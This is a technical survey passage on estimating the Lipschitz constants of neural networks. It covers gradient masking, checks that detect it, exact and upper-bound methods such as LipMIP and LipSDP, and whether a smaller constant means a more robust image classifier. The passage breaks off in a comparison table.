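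### The reply from CLEVER's authors

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that their method already avoids some kinds of gradient masking. It differentiates the logits, so a saturated softmax cannot make the gradient vanish. It also samples many points around each image, so some are likely to fall outside any small region where the gradients are misleading.

For staircases and other non-differentiable layers, Weng and colleagues used a technique from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018). The network runs normally in the forward direction, but the gradient calculation treats the layer $h$ as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives the gradient of $g$ at $h(x)$. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with random target classes. The average score was 0.36 for the plain network, 0.26 when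 the network first reduced colours from 8 bits to 3, and 0.28 when it first applied JPEG compression. Masking would have raised the scores above the plain network's, so the substitute gradient worked as intended.

Using logits helps the test-set maximum just as much as it helps CLEVER. The argument from random sampling does not apply to the test-set maximum, because it is taken over unmodified images. Adding a little noise to each image before differentiating would immediately reveal the wide ramps, but true jumps would still produce only zero gradients.

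The substitute gradient works for the rounded classifier. At an 8-bit image $h(x)=x$, so it equals the original classifier's gradient. But someone has to know which layer to replace, so the substitute doesn't answer Goodfellow's most practical objection, that a CLEVER score doesn't show whether masking has spoiled it. The substitute also isn't the derivative of the function under test, so its maximum need not be a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the first layer blanked out every image, $f$ would be constant, yet the substitute gradient could be large.

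The choice of substitute matters too. Units in spiking neural networks switch on abruptly, so training uses a smooth substitute for their derivative. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacks using the same substitute as training can be ineffective, and tries several instead.

Goodfellow also argued that on a digital computer every function is either constant or not Lipschitz, because rounded outputs change in jumps. This matters less for backpropagation, which, as Weng and colleagues noted, differentiates the formula rather than measuring changes in the rounded output. Rounding does cause a problem when it turns an intermediate value into exactly 0 or 1.

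### Saturated units

The loss gradient of a two-class classifier is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class, so the gradient can be exactly zero when the classifier is very confident in that class.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found this in networks that tell filled bubbles from empty ones on US ballots. For one mark, a ResNet-20 network produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the wrong class was then about $3\times10^{-43}$, which the software rounded to zero, and the gradient vanished at every pixel. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled or empty bubbles, the loss gradient was zero at all 1,000 such images they tested. Attacks on this network gave very different results depending on what they differentiated:

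| Largest change per pixel | Accuracy when the attack uses the loss | Accuracy when it uses the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, the attacker may replace the image completely, so no classifier can really keep 100% accuracy. These networks had no defence against attacks, and their confident predictions alone masked their gradients.

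Saturation can also reverse a comparison between models, giving the less robust one the smaller gradient. In CIFAR-10 measurements from *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), the average loss gradient on training images was 0.0001 for an undefended network and 0.0039 for one trained on perturbed images. Yet a multi-step attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy on training images to 0%, and the other's only to 69.5%. On test images, which the undefended network classified less accurately than training images, it had the larger average gradient, 0.25 compared with 0.024.

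Differentiating logits does not help with saturation in hidden layers. A sigmoid unit with input $z$ outputs $s=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and has slope $s(1-s)$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $s$ rounds to exactly 1 once $z$ exceeds about 17, and the computed slope is then zero. Using 64-bit arithmetic raises this threshold to about 37, but the true slope is already only $2\times10^{-9}$ at $z=20$. A perturbation that moves $z$ back towards zero can raise the slope to as much as $1/4$.

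### Sharp curvature after single-step training

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed inputs. A version that takes little compute calculates one gradient per image and moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that the gradient indicates will raise the loss. The network can learn to resist this single step without becoming robust if the loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there gives the wrong direction for a step of that size.

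Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss $\ell$ departs from a straight-line prediction within the attack budget $\varepsilon$:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

By the triangle inequality, the loss can change by at most

$$|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)|\le|\delta^{\top}\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

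The gradient at $x$ determines only the first term. On CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$, Qin and colleagues found values of $\gamma$ around 10 after training with one- or two-step attacks, and around 0.1 with four or more steps. A loss of 10 means the correct class has a probability of about 0.00005. The loss can therefore change enough to turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one without the gradient at $x$ showing it.

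This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, often sets in suddenly. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to multi-step attacks falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while robustness to the single-step attack rises. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a network every 100 batches during training on CIFAR-10. Between two consecutive copies, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unperturbed images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step attack directions dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, so the gradient at the image no longer indicated where the damaging perturbations were. Accuracy under a three-step attack still reached 86%.

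In Gomes's measurements, a collapsed network had 73% accuracy under the single-step attack and 0% under the multi-step one. Its average gradient norm on test images was 0.397, about 20 times that of a network trained with multi-step attacks. The loss rose steeply close to each image, then quickly fell again along the same direction. The maximum gradient norm over the test set would probably be high for this network and correctly indicate that it is not robust, but it could not show the size of the change at the attack radius.

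### Inputs outside the test set

Test points lie where data occur, but a perturbed input may not. Suppose all data lie on the line $x_2=0$ and a model has learned

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+50\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.01).$$

Raising $x_2$ by 0.03 changes the output by 1, even though the gradient at every data point is $(1,0)$, whose norm of 1 suggests that a perturbation of that length can change the output by at most 0.03. Ordinary training does not constrain the model away from the data, and an attacker can choose inputs there. Qin and colleagues attribute the collapse of accuracy under attack to this kind of shift in the distribution of inputs.

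A model can also be used on data from a different source. Mahmood and colleagues tested a small convolutional network, trained on clear bubbles, on 500 ordinary filled bubbles and found a loss gradient of exactly zero at every one. They also made artificial marks close to the borderline between filled and empty, and the gradient was zero at only 28 of 500 such marks. A test set of ordinary filled bubbles would have given a maximum gradient of zero and missed the nonzero gradients near the borderline.

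The quantile guarantee for the test-set maximum $m$ carries over only if the new distribution resembles the old one. If no region is more than $K$ times as likely under the new distribution, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test set, the share of new inputs steeper than $m$ is at most

$$\frac{K\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $K=100$, 10,000 test points and 95% confidence, the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. If the new source produces inputs that the old one never does, no finite $K$ exists and the test set provides no guarantee about those inputs.

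### Checks that reveal masking

The check that needs the least computation compares the largest gradient norm at the test points with the slopes between pairs of test images. If any of these slopes is larger, the function is steeper somewhere than it is at any test point. For the classifier that rounds to 8 bits, the slopes are the same as for the original network, so they are positive even though every gradient is zero.

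Slopes over the distance an attacker can move are more relevant to robustness than gradients at the test points. One can search for the perturbation that gives the largest slope, which *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) calls common practice. Its search on a generative model found a slope of 580, while no observed output was larger than 10. Two such outputs differ by at most 20, so a slope that steep cannot continue over an input distance of more than about 0.034. But the search follows gradients, so gradient masking can defeat it too.

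The step length determines what such a check can detect. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) tested their defence for ImageNet classifiers by comparing gradients with slopes along random directions, over distances of 0.01 or less, and found close agreement. But in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a random step of length 0.01 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.00003, too little to cross a rounding step of $1/255$. A classifier that rounds its inputs to 8 bits would pass the same test, because its gradient and slope would both be zero. The attacks in that study could change every pixel by $4/255$, a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1. Guesmi and Shafique also ran attacks that use no gradients. These fooled the defence less often than most gradient attacks did, which is better evidence against gradient masking.

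Gradients at attacked points can show whether an attack stopped too early. Let $x'$ be the input at which a pixelwise attack with budget $\varepsilon$ ends, and let $v$ be the gradient of the loss there. The first-order stationary condition is

$$\varepsilon\|v\|_1-(x'-x)^{\top}v,$$

the largest further increase in the loss that the gradient predicts within the budget. It is near zero if the attack has converged. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, saw it jump at the point in training where masking began. It has a blind spot, though: on a staircase $v=0$, so the measure is zero and the attack appears to have converged without having moved at all.

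Attacks that use no gradients avoid this problem. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with TRADES, a popular multi-step method of adversarial training, changing only the random seed:

| Training run | Ten-step gradient attack | Square Attack (random search) | AutoAttack (four attacks combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Masked | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

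The figures are accuracies under attack. The masked network looks like the more robust of the two when judged by the gradient attack alone. Masking occurred in 7 of 10 runs at these settings.

Another option is to build the perturbation on a different model and transfer it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) recommends this for heavily quantized networks, which store numbers at low precision and so contain rounding functions with zero derivative almost everywhere. Transferred attacks can also provide evidence against gradient masking. *AERIAL* (2026) attacked 8-bit networks that classify brain recordings and found no sign of masking, since direct attacks left 22.57% accuracy and attacks transferred from the full-precision version left 22.78%. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a simpler test on a defence that compresses images before classifying them. Replacing the defence's gradient with random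 noise made little difference to the attack, so the gradient contained almost no useful information.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs in 2018:

- single-step attacks beat multi-step ones
- attacks without access to the model beat attacks with access
- attacks with no size limit sometimes fail
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger budget does not make attacks more successful

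*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of the nine defences it examined from one conference relied on uninformative gradients. Its attacks broke six completely and one partially.

Any of these signs is good evidence of masking, but masking can occur without them. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, randomised, multimodal and agentic systems. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that masks gradients by adding random noise inside the network, yet shows none of the five signs. On 100 ImageNet classes, the defence raised accuracy under a ten-step attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, lower than without the defence.

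## How close does the test-set maximum come to the true constant in practice?

The accuracy of the maximum depends mostly on how many inputs and linear pieces the network has. For networks with two inputs or with a handful of ReLUs, sampled maxima have come within about 6% of the best available value, and sometimes within 0.01%. For digit classifiers with 40 to 60 ReLUs, they have fallen 17% to 42% short of the exact constant. Nobody can compute the exact constant of large image classifiers, so the evidence for those networks is indirect.

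### Denser sampling around the data

Khromov and Singh make the main case that the maximum over the data is close to the true constant. Their clearest example is a toy problem with two inputs. They drew 15 training points from each of three overlapping clusters and trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 units until it classified all 45 points correctly. The largest Jacobian norm over the training points was 135.8. A search over a million points in the surrounding square found 144.2, 6% more, and a search over a square twice as wide found no larger value. The upper bound from multiplying the layer bounds was 389.1.

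They argue that the gap is small because the network's output changes fastest near its decision boundaries, and these boundaries pass close to the training points. Adversarial examples support the claim that the boundaries are close, since a small perturbation can only change the prediction if a boundary is nearby.

The toy problem makes this outcome more likely, however. The clusters overlap so much that some training points lie among points of another class. A network that classifies all of them correctly has to put a boundary around each stray point, so it is steep right next to its training data. The network has no such boundaries around new test points, so the maximum over 45 test points could be noticeably lower.

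For larger problems, Khromov and Singh compared the maximum over the training data with the maximum over a bigger set of inputs. For a network that classified digit-like signals with 40 input values, the bigger set contained the 4,000 training signals, 1,000 test signals and a million weighted averages of two signals. The maximum over this set was much closer to the training maximum than to the product of the layer bounds.

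On ImageNet, they computed the Jacobian norm of ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50, for every training image. They then took the 1,000 images with the largest norms and averaged them in pairs. The norms for these averages were higher than for ordinary images, but by less than a factor of two. For ResNet50, the product of the layer bounds was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the maximum over the data. They concluded that the maximum represents the effective Lipschitz constant far better than the product does.

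They also tried inputs that an attacker might produce. For six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they perturbed each training image with a 1,000-step attack of Euclidean size up to 0.5 and recomputed the maximum:

| Network width | Largest norm, original images | Largest norm, attacked images | Largest slope from an image to its attacked version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148.3 | 139.5 | 118.2 |
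| 7 | 633.7 | 658.0 | 507.0 |
| 10 | 756.4 | 739.0 | 601.2 |
| 20 | 172.2 | 173.1 | 140.5 |
| 30 | 123.6 | 129.1 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 106.4 | 102.1 | 86.8 |

The attack raised the maximum by at most 4.5% for three networks and lowered it for the other three. Adding random noise to the digit-like signals also made little difference.

The last column is the more useful evidence about robustness. In every network, the largest slope over the whole length of an attack was about 80% of the largest gradient norm. The gradient norms at the data points therefore reflect how much the output changes over the distances an attacker can use, which they would not do under gradient masking.

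### What these comparisons leave open

The comparison with the layer product has the same weakness as the earlier argument of Finlay and colleagues, since a very loose upper bound does not show that the lower bound is tight. The gap of 40 orders of magnitude depends partly on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the weights and bias going into one ReLU by 1,000 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 1,000 leaves the network's function unchanged, but can increase the product of the layer bounds almost a thousandfold. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that any ReLU network has an equivalent version with an arbitrarily large product. The gap between the two bounds can therefore grow without limit while the error of the test-set maximum stays the same.

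The averaged images cover only a small part of the input space. All weighted averages of 1,000 images lie in a flat slice with at most 999 dimensions, while the full space has 150,528. An adversarial perturbation generally points out of that slice. Khromov and Singh also tested only the midpoint of each pair, and even if the function is steep at both images, there is no reason to expect it to be steeper at their midpoint.

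Attacked images leave the slice, but they are chosen for high loss. Finding steep inputs would require maximising the gradient norm itself. Random noise is also a weak test, because random directions can miss what a deliberate search finds easily, as Szegedy and colleagues found for misclassification.

Another of Khromov and Singh's experiments shows that the maximum had not settled. They took the Jacobian norms of ResNet18 on the full ImageNet training set and computed the average maximum over 1,000 random subsets of each size:

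| Images in the subset | Average maximum | Shortfall from the full training set |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 220.5 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 235.0 | 16% |
| 200,000 | 249.3 | 11% |
| 400,000 | 262.2 | 6% |

They conclude from these figures that a moderate subset is good enough for their purposes. But each of the first two doublings added about 14 to the maximum, and the third added 13, so the maximum was still rising by almost the same amount with each doubling. The full training set gives about 279, and another million photographs would probably have given more. The maximum over 50,000 images, the size of ImageNet's standard validation set, is 21% below the full training set's maximum, which is only a lower bound on the true constant.

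### How exact values and upper bounds are computed

Measuring the error requires the exact Lipschitz constant, and the hardness results discussed earlier limit the networks for which computing it is practical. Jordan and Dimakis proved theirs by relating the constant to the classic problem of finding the largest set of points in a graph with no two joined by a line. Even approximating the size of that set is hard. An exact method is therefore likely to take exponential time on some networks, although it may be much faster on others.

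Their own exact method, LipMIP, uses mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear quantity when some of the variables must be whole numbers. It starts from the form of a ReLU network's gradient,

$$\nabla f(x)=W_1^{\top}D_1W_2^{\top}D_2\cdots c,$$

where the $W_i$ are the weight matrices, $c$ holds the output weights, and each $D_i$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on at $x$ and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. LipMIP makes each of these states a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. Multiplying a number $z$ by such a state is not a linear operation, but if $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$, four linear inequalities give the same result:

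$$la\le y\le ua,\qquad z-u(1-a)\le y\le z-l(1-a).$$

The inequalities force $y=z$ when $a=1$ and $y=0$ when $a=0$. Further inequalities tie the states to an input in the chosen region, so LipMIP searches only combinations of states that occur there. A standard solver then finds the combination with the largest gradient norm. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound. Allowing the states to take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into an ordinary linear program, called LipLP, which is much faster to solve but gives only an upper bound.

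LipSDP, a method from 2019, uses semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. When a ReLU's input changes, its output never changes in the opposite direction or by a larger amount. If the input changes by $\Delta z$ and the output by $\Delta y$, then $\Delta y(\Delta y-\Delta z)\le0$. LipSDP takes a weighted sum of these inequalities over all the ReLUs and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable Lipschitz bound.

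A small example shows what each method can detect. The network

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$$

equals $x$ for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so its constant is 1. The weight matrices have norms $\sqrt{13}$ and $\sqrt2$, and their product is 5.1. Reasoning about slopes alone allows the first ReLU to be fully on while the second is off, so it can't prove anything better than 3. LipMIP finds the exact value, because it takes into account that both ReLUs switch at the same input. A test-set maximum is also exact here if at least one test point is positive.

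LipSDP returns a bound of 3 because it ignores the biases, not because the slope argument is flawed. Its bound must also hold for the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-10)$, which has the same weights and a slope of 3 between 0 and 5. Kuang and colleagues show that ignoring the biases can make semidefinite bounds too large by a factor proportional to the width of a layer, and that the error can compound from layer to layer.

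### Sampled maxima against exact constants

In 2020, Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure the errors of the other methods. They trained 20 networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. For each network they computed the exact constant on 20 small cubes with random centres, in which every pixel could vary by 0.1 in either direction. These are the average errors for pixelwise perturbations:

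| Method | What it gives | Average error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at 1,000 random points | lower bound | −42% | 0.3 s |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 s |
| LipMIP | exact value | 0% | 69 s |
| LipLP | upper bound | +39% | 0.2 s |
| LipSDP | upper bound | +114% | 21 s |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | under 0.001 s |

The sampled maximum was too low by a factor of about 1.7. LipLP, a proven upper bound, took less time and was too high by a factor of only 1.4, so it came closer to the true constant on these networks. Part of the error of LipSDP and the layer product comes from converting between norms, since both bound the Euclidean constant and must be multiplied by $\sqrt{784}=28$ to cover pixelwise changes.

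More samples would not have helped much. CLEVER uses 512,000 gradient norms, and its fitted endpoint cannot lie below the largest. That endpoint was still 37% too low on average, so the largest norm must have been at least that far below the true constant on average. This fits the slow convergence that theory predicts in high dimension.

The results were different for networks with ten inputs, where the region was the whole unit cube. The sampled maximum was 33% too low, but LipLP was now 362% too high, because it can rule out far fewer combinations of ReLU states over a large region. CLEVER's extrapolation gave an estimate that was 28% too high, whereas its estimates for the digit classifiers were too low. Jordan and Dimakis also tracked one network during training and found that the absolute errors of the estimates grew.

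Nazarov and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 on smaller classifiers of 1s and 7s, with many more samples. For each method they ran five evaluations and reported the best:

| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Random points | Exact constant | Sampled maximum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 5,000 | 77.085 | 77.080 | −0.007% |
| 8, 8 | 16 | 10,000 | 79.25 | 79.02 | −0.3% |
| 20, 20 | 40 | 150,000 | 349.7 | 277.2 | −21% |

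All three networks have 784 inputs, so input dimension alone doesn't determine the accuracy. The number of linear pieces helps explain the difference. Eight ReLUs have at most $2^8=256$ on-off combinations, each giving one linear piece, and 5,000 random points can reach most of the large pieces. Sixteen ReLUs have at most 65,536 combinations, but 40 have up to about $10^{12}$, so 150,000 points can reach only a tiny fraction of them. LipSDP's estimates for the same networks were 31% to 37% too high.

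For deeper networks, LipMIP ran out of time, but an upper bound still limits the possible error. With three hidden layers of 8 ReLUs, 100,000 random points gave a maximum of 89.9, and LipMIP had reached an upper bound of 114.5 when it stopped after two minutes. The sampled value is therefore at most about 21% too low. With five such layers, the sampled maximum was 94.1 and the best upper bound, from LipSDP, was 429.1, so the true constant could be anywhere between the two.

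Neither study took its maximum over test images. The random points were mostly noise that doesn't look like digits, and the exact constants apply to a region that includes the same noise. If networks are steepest near the data, as Khromov and Singh argue, real digits might have given higher maxima than random points, but they might also have given lower ones, since an accurate classifier can be flat around typical digits. A direct test would be to compute the exact constant on a small cube around each test image and compare the largest of these constants with the test-set maximum.

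### Networks whose constant is known in advance

Another way to get a ground truth is to construct a network with a known constant. *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms* (Piat, Fadili and colleagues, 2022) does this with ReLU networks whose Euclidean constant is exactly 1. Each weight matrix preserves length along one direction and shrinks every other direction by a random factor. Each layer maps its preserved direction to the one the next layer preserves, and this output direction has no negative components, so the ReLUs leave it unchanged. An input along the first preserved direction keeps its length through the whole network, so the constant is at least 1. The constant also cannot exceed the product of the layer norms, which is 1.

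Piat and colleagues then searched for the steepest slope between randomly sampled inputs. The estimates became worse as the input dimension grew but hardly depended on depth, while LipSDP came close to 1 on the networks small enough for it to handle. They warn against ranking methods by this test, because the construction makes the layer product exact and favours any method that follows one dominant direction. The test is more useful for exposing failures. Because they measured slopes and not gradients, the experiment exaggerates the effect of dimension on a test-set maximum.

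For networks with random weights, theorems give the approximate size of the true constant, so the test-set maximum can be compared with it even in high dimension. *Near-optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) relates the constant of a wide random network to a vector $g$ with one independent standard normal entry per input coordinate. For perturbations limited in the Euclidean or pixelwise norm, the constant is roughly comparable to the dual norm of $g$. For perturbations limited in the $\ell_1$ norm, it is roughly comparable to the Euclidean norm of $g$ rather than the dual norm, which is the largest entry in absolute value. For deep networks, the paper's upper and lower bounds match only up to logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the depth.

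The gradient of such a network at one fixed input behaves much like $g$. For Euclidean and pixelwise perturbations, a single random input therefore gives a value of roughly the right size, up to the same factors. For $\ell_1$ perturbations, that value can be much too low. With 3,072 input coordinates, the Euclidean norm of $g$ is about 55, but its largest entry is only about 4, and the maximum over 10,000 test points is unlikely to exceed 6. The gradient concentrates on one coordinate at some inputs, but random points are almost never among them. The effect is smaller with only 16 input coordinates, where Jordan and Dimakis found that using 1,000 random points underestimated the $\ell_1$ constant of random networks by 30%.

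These theorems apply to untrained networks. Training makes the function much steeper in some regions than in others, and Khromov and Singh found that the Jacobian norms of residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a long upper tail. With such a tail, the norm at one random input is a much poorer estimate of the maximum.

### Searching for steeper inputs

The test-set maximum covers only points already collected. A search can start from those points and move towards steeper ones. The result is still a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, with the same exception for kinks as before. It can't be lower than the test-set maximum if the search keeps the largest value it finds.

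For a smooth network, the natural method is gradient ascent on the Jacobian norm:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\eta\,\nabla_x\|J(x_k)\|\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the point back into the allowed region if it has left. In the earlier example, the gradient norm is $10(1-r^2)$ at distance $r$ from the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, and ten thousand random points gave an average maximum of 1.8. The gradient of the norm is $-20x$, so with $\eta=0.025$ each step halves the distance to the centre. Starting from the surface, five steps reach a norm of 9.99. The dimension makes no difference, because the ascent follows a direction and doesn't rely on a random point landing near the peak. If there are many peaks, though, the ascent may stop at a low one, so it needs many starting points, which the test set provides.

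Piat and colleagues used this ascent as one step in training networks to have a chosen Lipschitz constant. The resulting networks' constants followed the chosen values fairly well, but the researchers did not use these networks as benchmarks, because the ascent is not guaranteed to find the true maximum.

The method needs second derivatives, so Piat and colleagues used a smoother activation than ReLU. In a ReLU network, $\nabla_x\|J(x)\|$ is zero almost everywhere, so gradient ascent doesn't move the input. A ReLU network can still be tested by running the ascent on a copy with a smooth activation, then computing the original network's gradient at the inputs found. The lower bound remains valid because the copy is used only to choose the inputs.

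Nazarov and colleagues' adaptive sampling needs no second derivatives, so it works directly on ReLU networks. On the classifier with two layers of 20 ReLUs, it raised the maximum from 277.2 to 290.1 with the same 150,000 samples, reducing the error from 21% to 17%. But it took 45 seconds instead of 12, and plain sampling could have drawn several hundred thousand more points in the extra time. On the two smallest networks in the table above, it made practically no difference.

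High dimension limits this method too. Each split halves a box along only one input, and splits become rarer as sampling continues. On the doubling schedule that Nazarov and colleagues used in their low-dimensional tests, 150,000 samples would produce 17 splits, leaving at least 767 of the 784 pixels undivided. They also note that the result depends on a setting that balances exploring new boxes against returning to promising ones. A poor choice can leave the steepest region unexplored for a long time.

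### How far upper bounds reach in 2026

When the exact constant is unknown, only a good upper bound can show that a test-set maximum is close to it. Nazarov and colleagues tested how deep a network each method could handle within 60 seconds, using untrained networks with 64 ReLUs per layer. LipMIP reached 3 layers, LipSDP reached 9, and sampling with 50,000 points reached 11. They report that the best semidefinite methods could handle shallow networks with hundreds of neurons per layer, far fewer than many practical applications use.

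Newer methods split the problem into smaller ones. Kuang and colleagues explain that ECLipsE replaces LipSDP's single large matrix problem with one problem per layer. Each layer gets its own way of measuring distance, chosen so that the distance between two inputs never grows as they pass through the network. On a ReLU digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, ECLipsE gave a bound of 17.9 in just under five minutes, compared with 26.8 for the product of the layer norms.

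More than half of that improvement came from a much simpler step, rescaling the ReLUs to make the layer product as small as possible without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues searched for this rescaling and got a product of 21.9 in 31 seconds. The search is worth doing before comparing a test-set maximum with a layer product, because it removes the part of the gap that depends only on how the weights are written. They also list several exact methods that have followed LipMIP, including an approach from October 2026 that combines semidefinite bounds with an exponential-time search, but none of these avoids the long worst-case running time.

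The main proposal of Kuang and colleagues is to train networks for which the simple product is already a good bound. They replace each ReLU with a pair of outputs, $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. The derivative of the pair is $(-\sin x,\cos x)$, which has length 1 at every input, so no unit ever switches off. The pair also makes biases unnecessary, because

$$w_1\sin(x+b_1)+w_2\sin(x+b_2)=A\cos x+B\sin x$$

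for suitable $A$ and $B$. If the two waves on the left cancel, $A$ and $B$ are both zero and the product of the weight norms shows it. With separate biases, the product would have counted both waves at full strength.

During training, they add the product to the loss with a penalty weight, which rises when the product is above the chosen limit and falls when it is below. For a network with purely linear layers that must reproduce its input, they prove that the smallest possible product equals the true constant. On handwritten digits, they compared their networks with four designs based on semidefinite bounds and a ReLU network trained with the same penalty. Their networks had the lowest training loss at seven of ten limits between 10 and 100. Every method had a test accuracy above 98%.

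The low loss suggests that the product was not much larger than the true constant, but it doesn't measure the gap between them. A test-set maximum could limit how large that gap can be. If a network has a proven bound of 10 and its largest gradient norm over the test set is 8, the true constant lies between 8 and 10, and the test-set maximum is at most 20% too low.

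## Does a smaller Lipschitz constant mean a more robust classifier?

A smaller Lipschitz constant does not by itself make a classifier more robust, because robustness also depends on the margin. Ranking classifiers by their Lipschitz constants could therefore misorder them by robustness, even if every constant were known exactly.

### The scale of the logits

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives the predicted class a logit 2 higher than the other's on some photograph, and the difference between the two logits has Lipschitz constant 8. The certified radius is $2/8=0.25$. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises the gap to 20 and the constant to 80, so the radius is still $20/80=0.25$. Scaling doesn't change which logit is larger, so the two classifiers make the same prediction on every input, and any attack that fools one fools the other. Comparing only their constants would wrongly suggest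 that the original is ten times more robust.

The same step works in reverse. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant $L$ gives a network with constant 1 and the same accuracy and robustness. Rescaling can therefore make the constant small without changing either, so only the ratio of the constant to the margin can matter.

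The training loss largely determines the scale. For two classes, the usual loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the lead of the correct logit. At a lead of 2 the loss is 0.13, and at a lead of 20 it is about $2\times10^{-9}$. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, scaling up the logits always lowers the loss. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives this loss to zero, the Lipschitz constant grows without limit. Their simplest example has two training points, at $-1$ and $1$, with opposite labels. With the model $f(x)=wx$, training goes like this:

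| $w$ | Loss | Lipschitz constant | Distance from each point to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 10 | 1 |

The Lipschitz constant rises tenfold while robustness stays the same. Something similar may happen in real networks. In a digit classifier that Béthune and colleagues trained for 25 epochs, the norm of the weights grew fivefold while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

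In their notation, the temperature $\tau$ multiplies the logits inside the loss. Training $f$ with $\tau=10$ gives the same loss as training $10f$ with $\tau=1$, so limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 at $\tau=10$ is equivalent to limiting it to 10 at $\tau=1$. Most software sets $\tau=1$ by default. Engineers also often divide the logits by some number after training to make the model's probabilities less overconfident. Dividing by 2 halves the Lipschitz constant without changing any predicted class.

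Training with a different loss can change both the scale of a network's outputs and its decisions. Saito and Roy (2018), in *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the usual loss with squared error and reported much smaller upper bounds on the constant, along with higher accuracy under most attacks. How much of the accuracy gain reflects real robustness is unclear. On CIFAR-10, one squared-error network kept 60.8% accuracy under one multi-step pixelwise attack but only 24.0% under another with the same budget. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 24.0%, and the higher figure is partly due to a weak attack. The network trained with the usual loss kept about 4% under either attack.

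Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant removes the effect of scaling all the logits equally, but not the effect of scaling them by different amounts at different inputs. For example, a two-class classifier with one input and logit difference $g(x)=x$ has a global constant of 1. If $g$ is changed to rise ten times as fast above $x=2$, its sign and therefore every prediction stay the same, but the global constant becomes 10. At $x=1$, the ratio of margin to constant falls from 1 to 0.1, although the decision boundary is still a distance of 1 away. The local constant on the ball of radius 1 around that input is still 1, so using it gives the correct radius.

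Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) apply this reasoning to training in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. They observe that a larger logit margin does not necessarily move the decision boundary further from the data, because the logits may change rapidly near the boundary. Their method therefore penalises examples for which a smooth version of the certified radius is small. Scaling up the logits can't reduce this penalty in the limit where the smooth version equals the certified radius.

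### Maximum, mean or quantile

Robust accuracy is the share of test points that a classifier still gets right under attack, so every point counts equally, whereas the largest gradient norm depends on only one point. Suppose three classifiers have a margin of 1 at every test point and behave linearly around it. An attack of size 0.5 then succeeds wherever the gradient norm is above 2.

| Classifier | Gradient norms at the test points | Maximum | Mean | 95% quantile | Accuracy under attack |
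|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at one point in 10,000, 1 at the rest | 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 99.99% |
| B | 4 at 40% of points, 0.1 at the rest | 4 | 1.66 | 4 | 60% |
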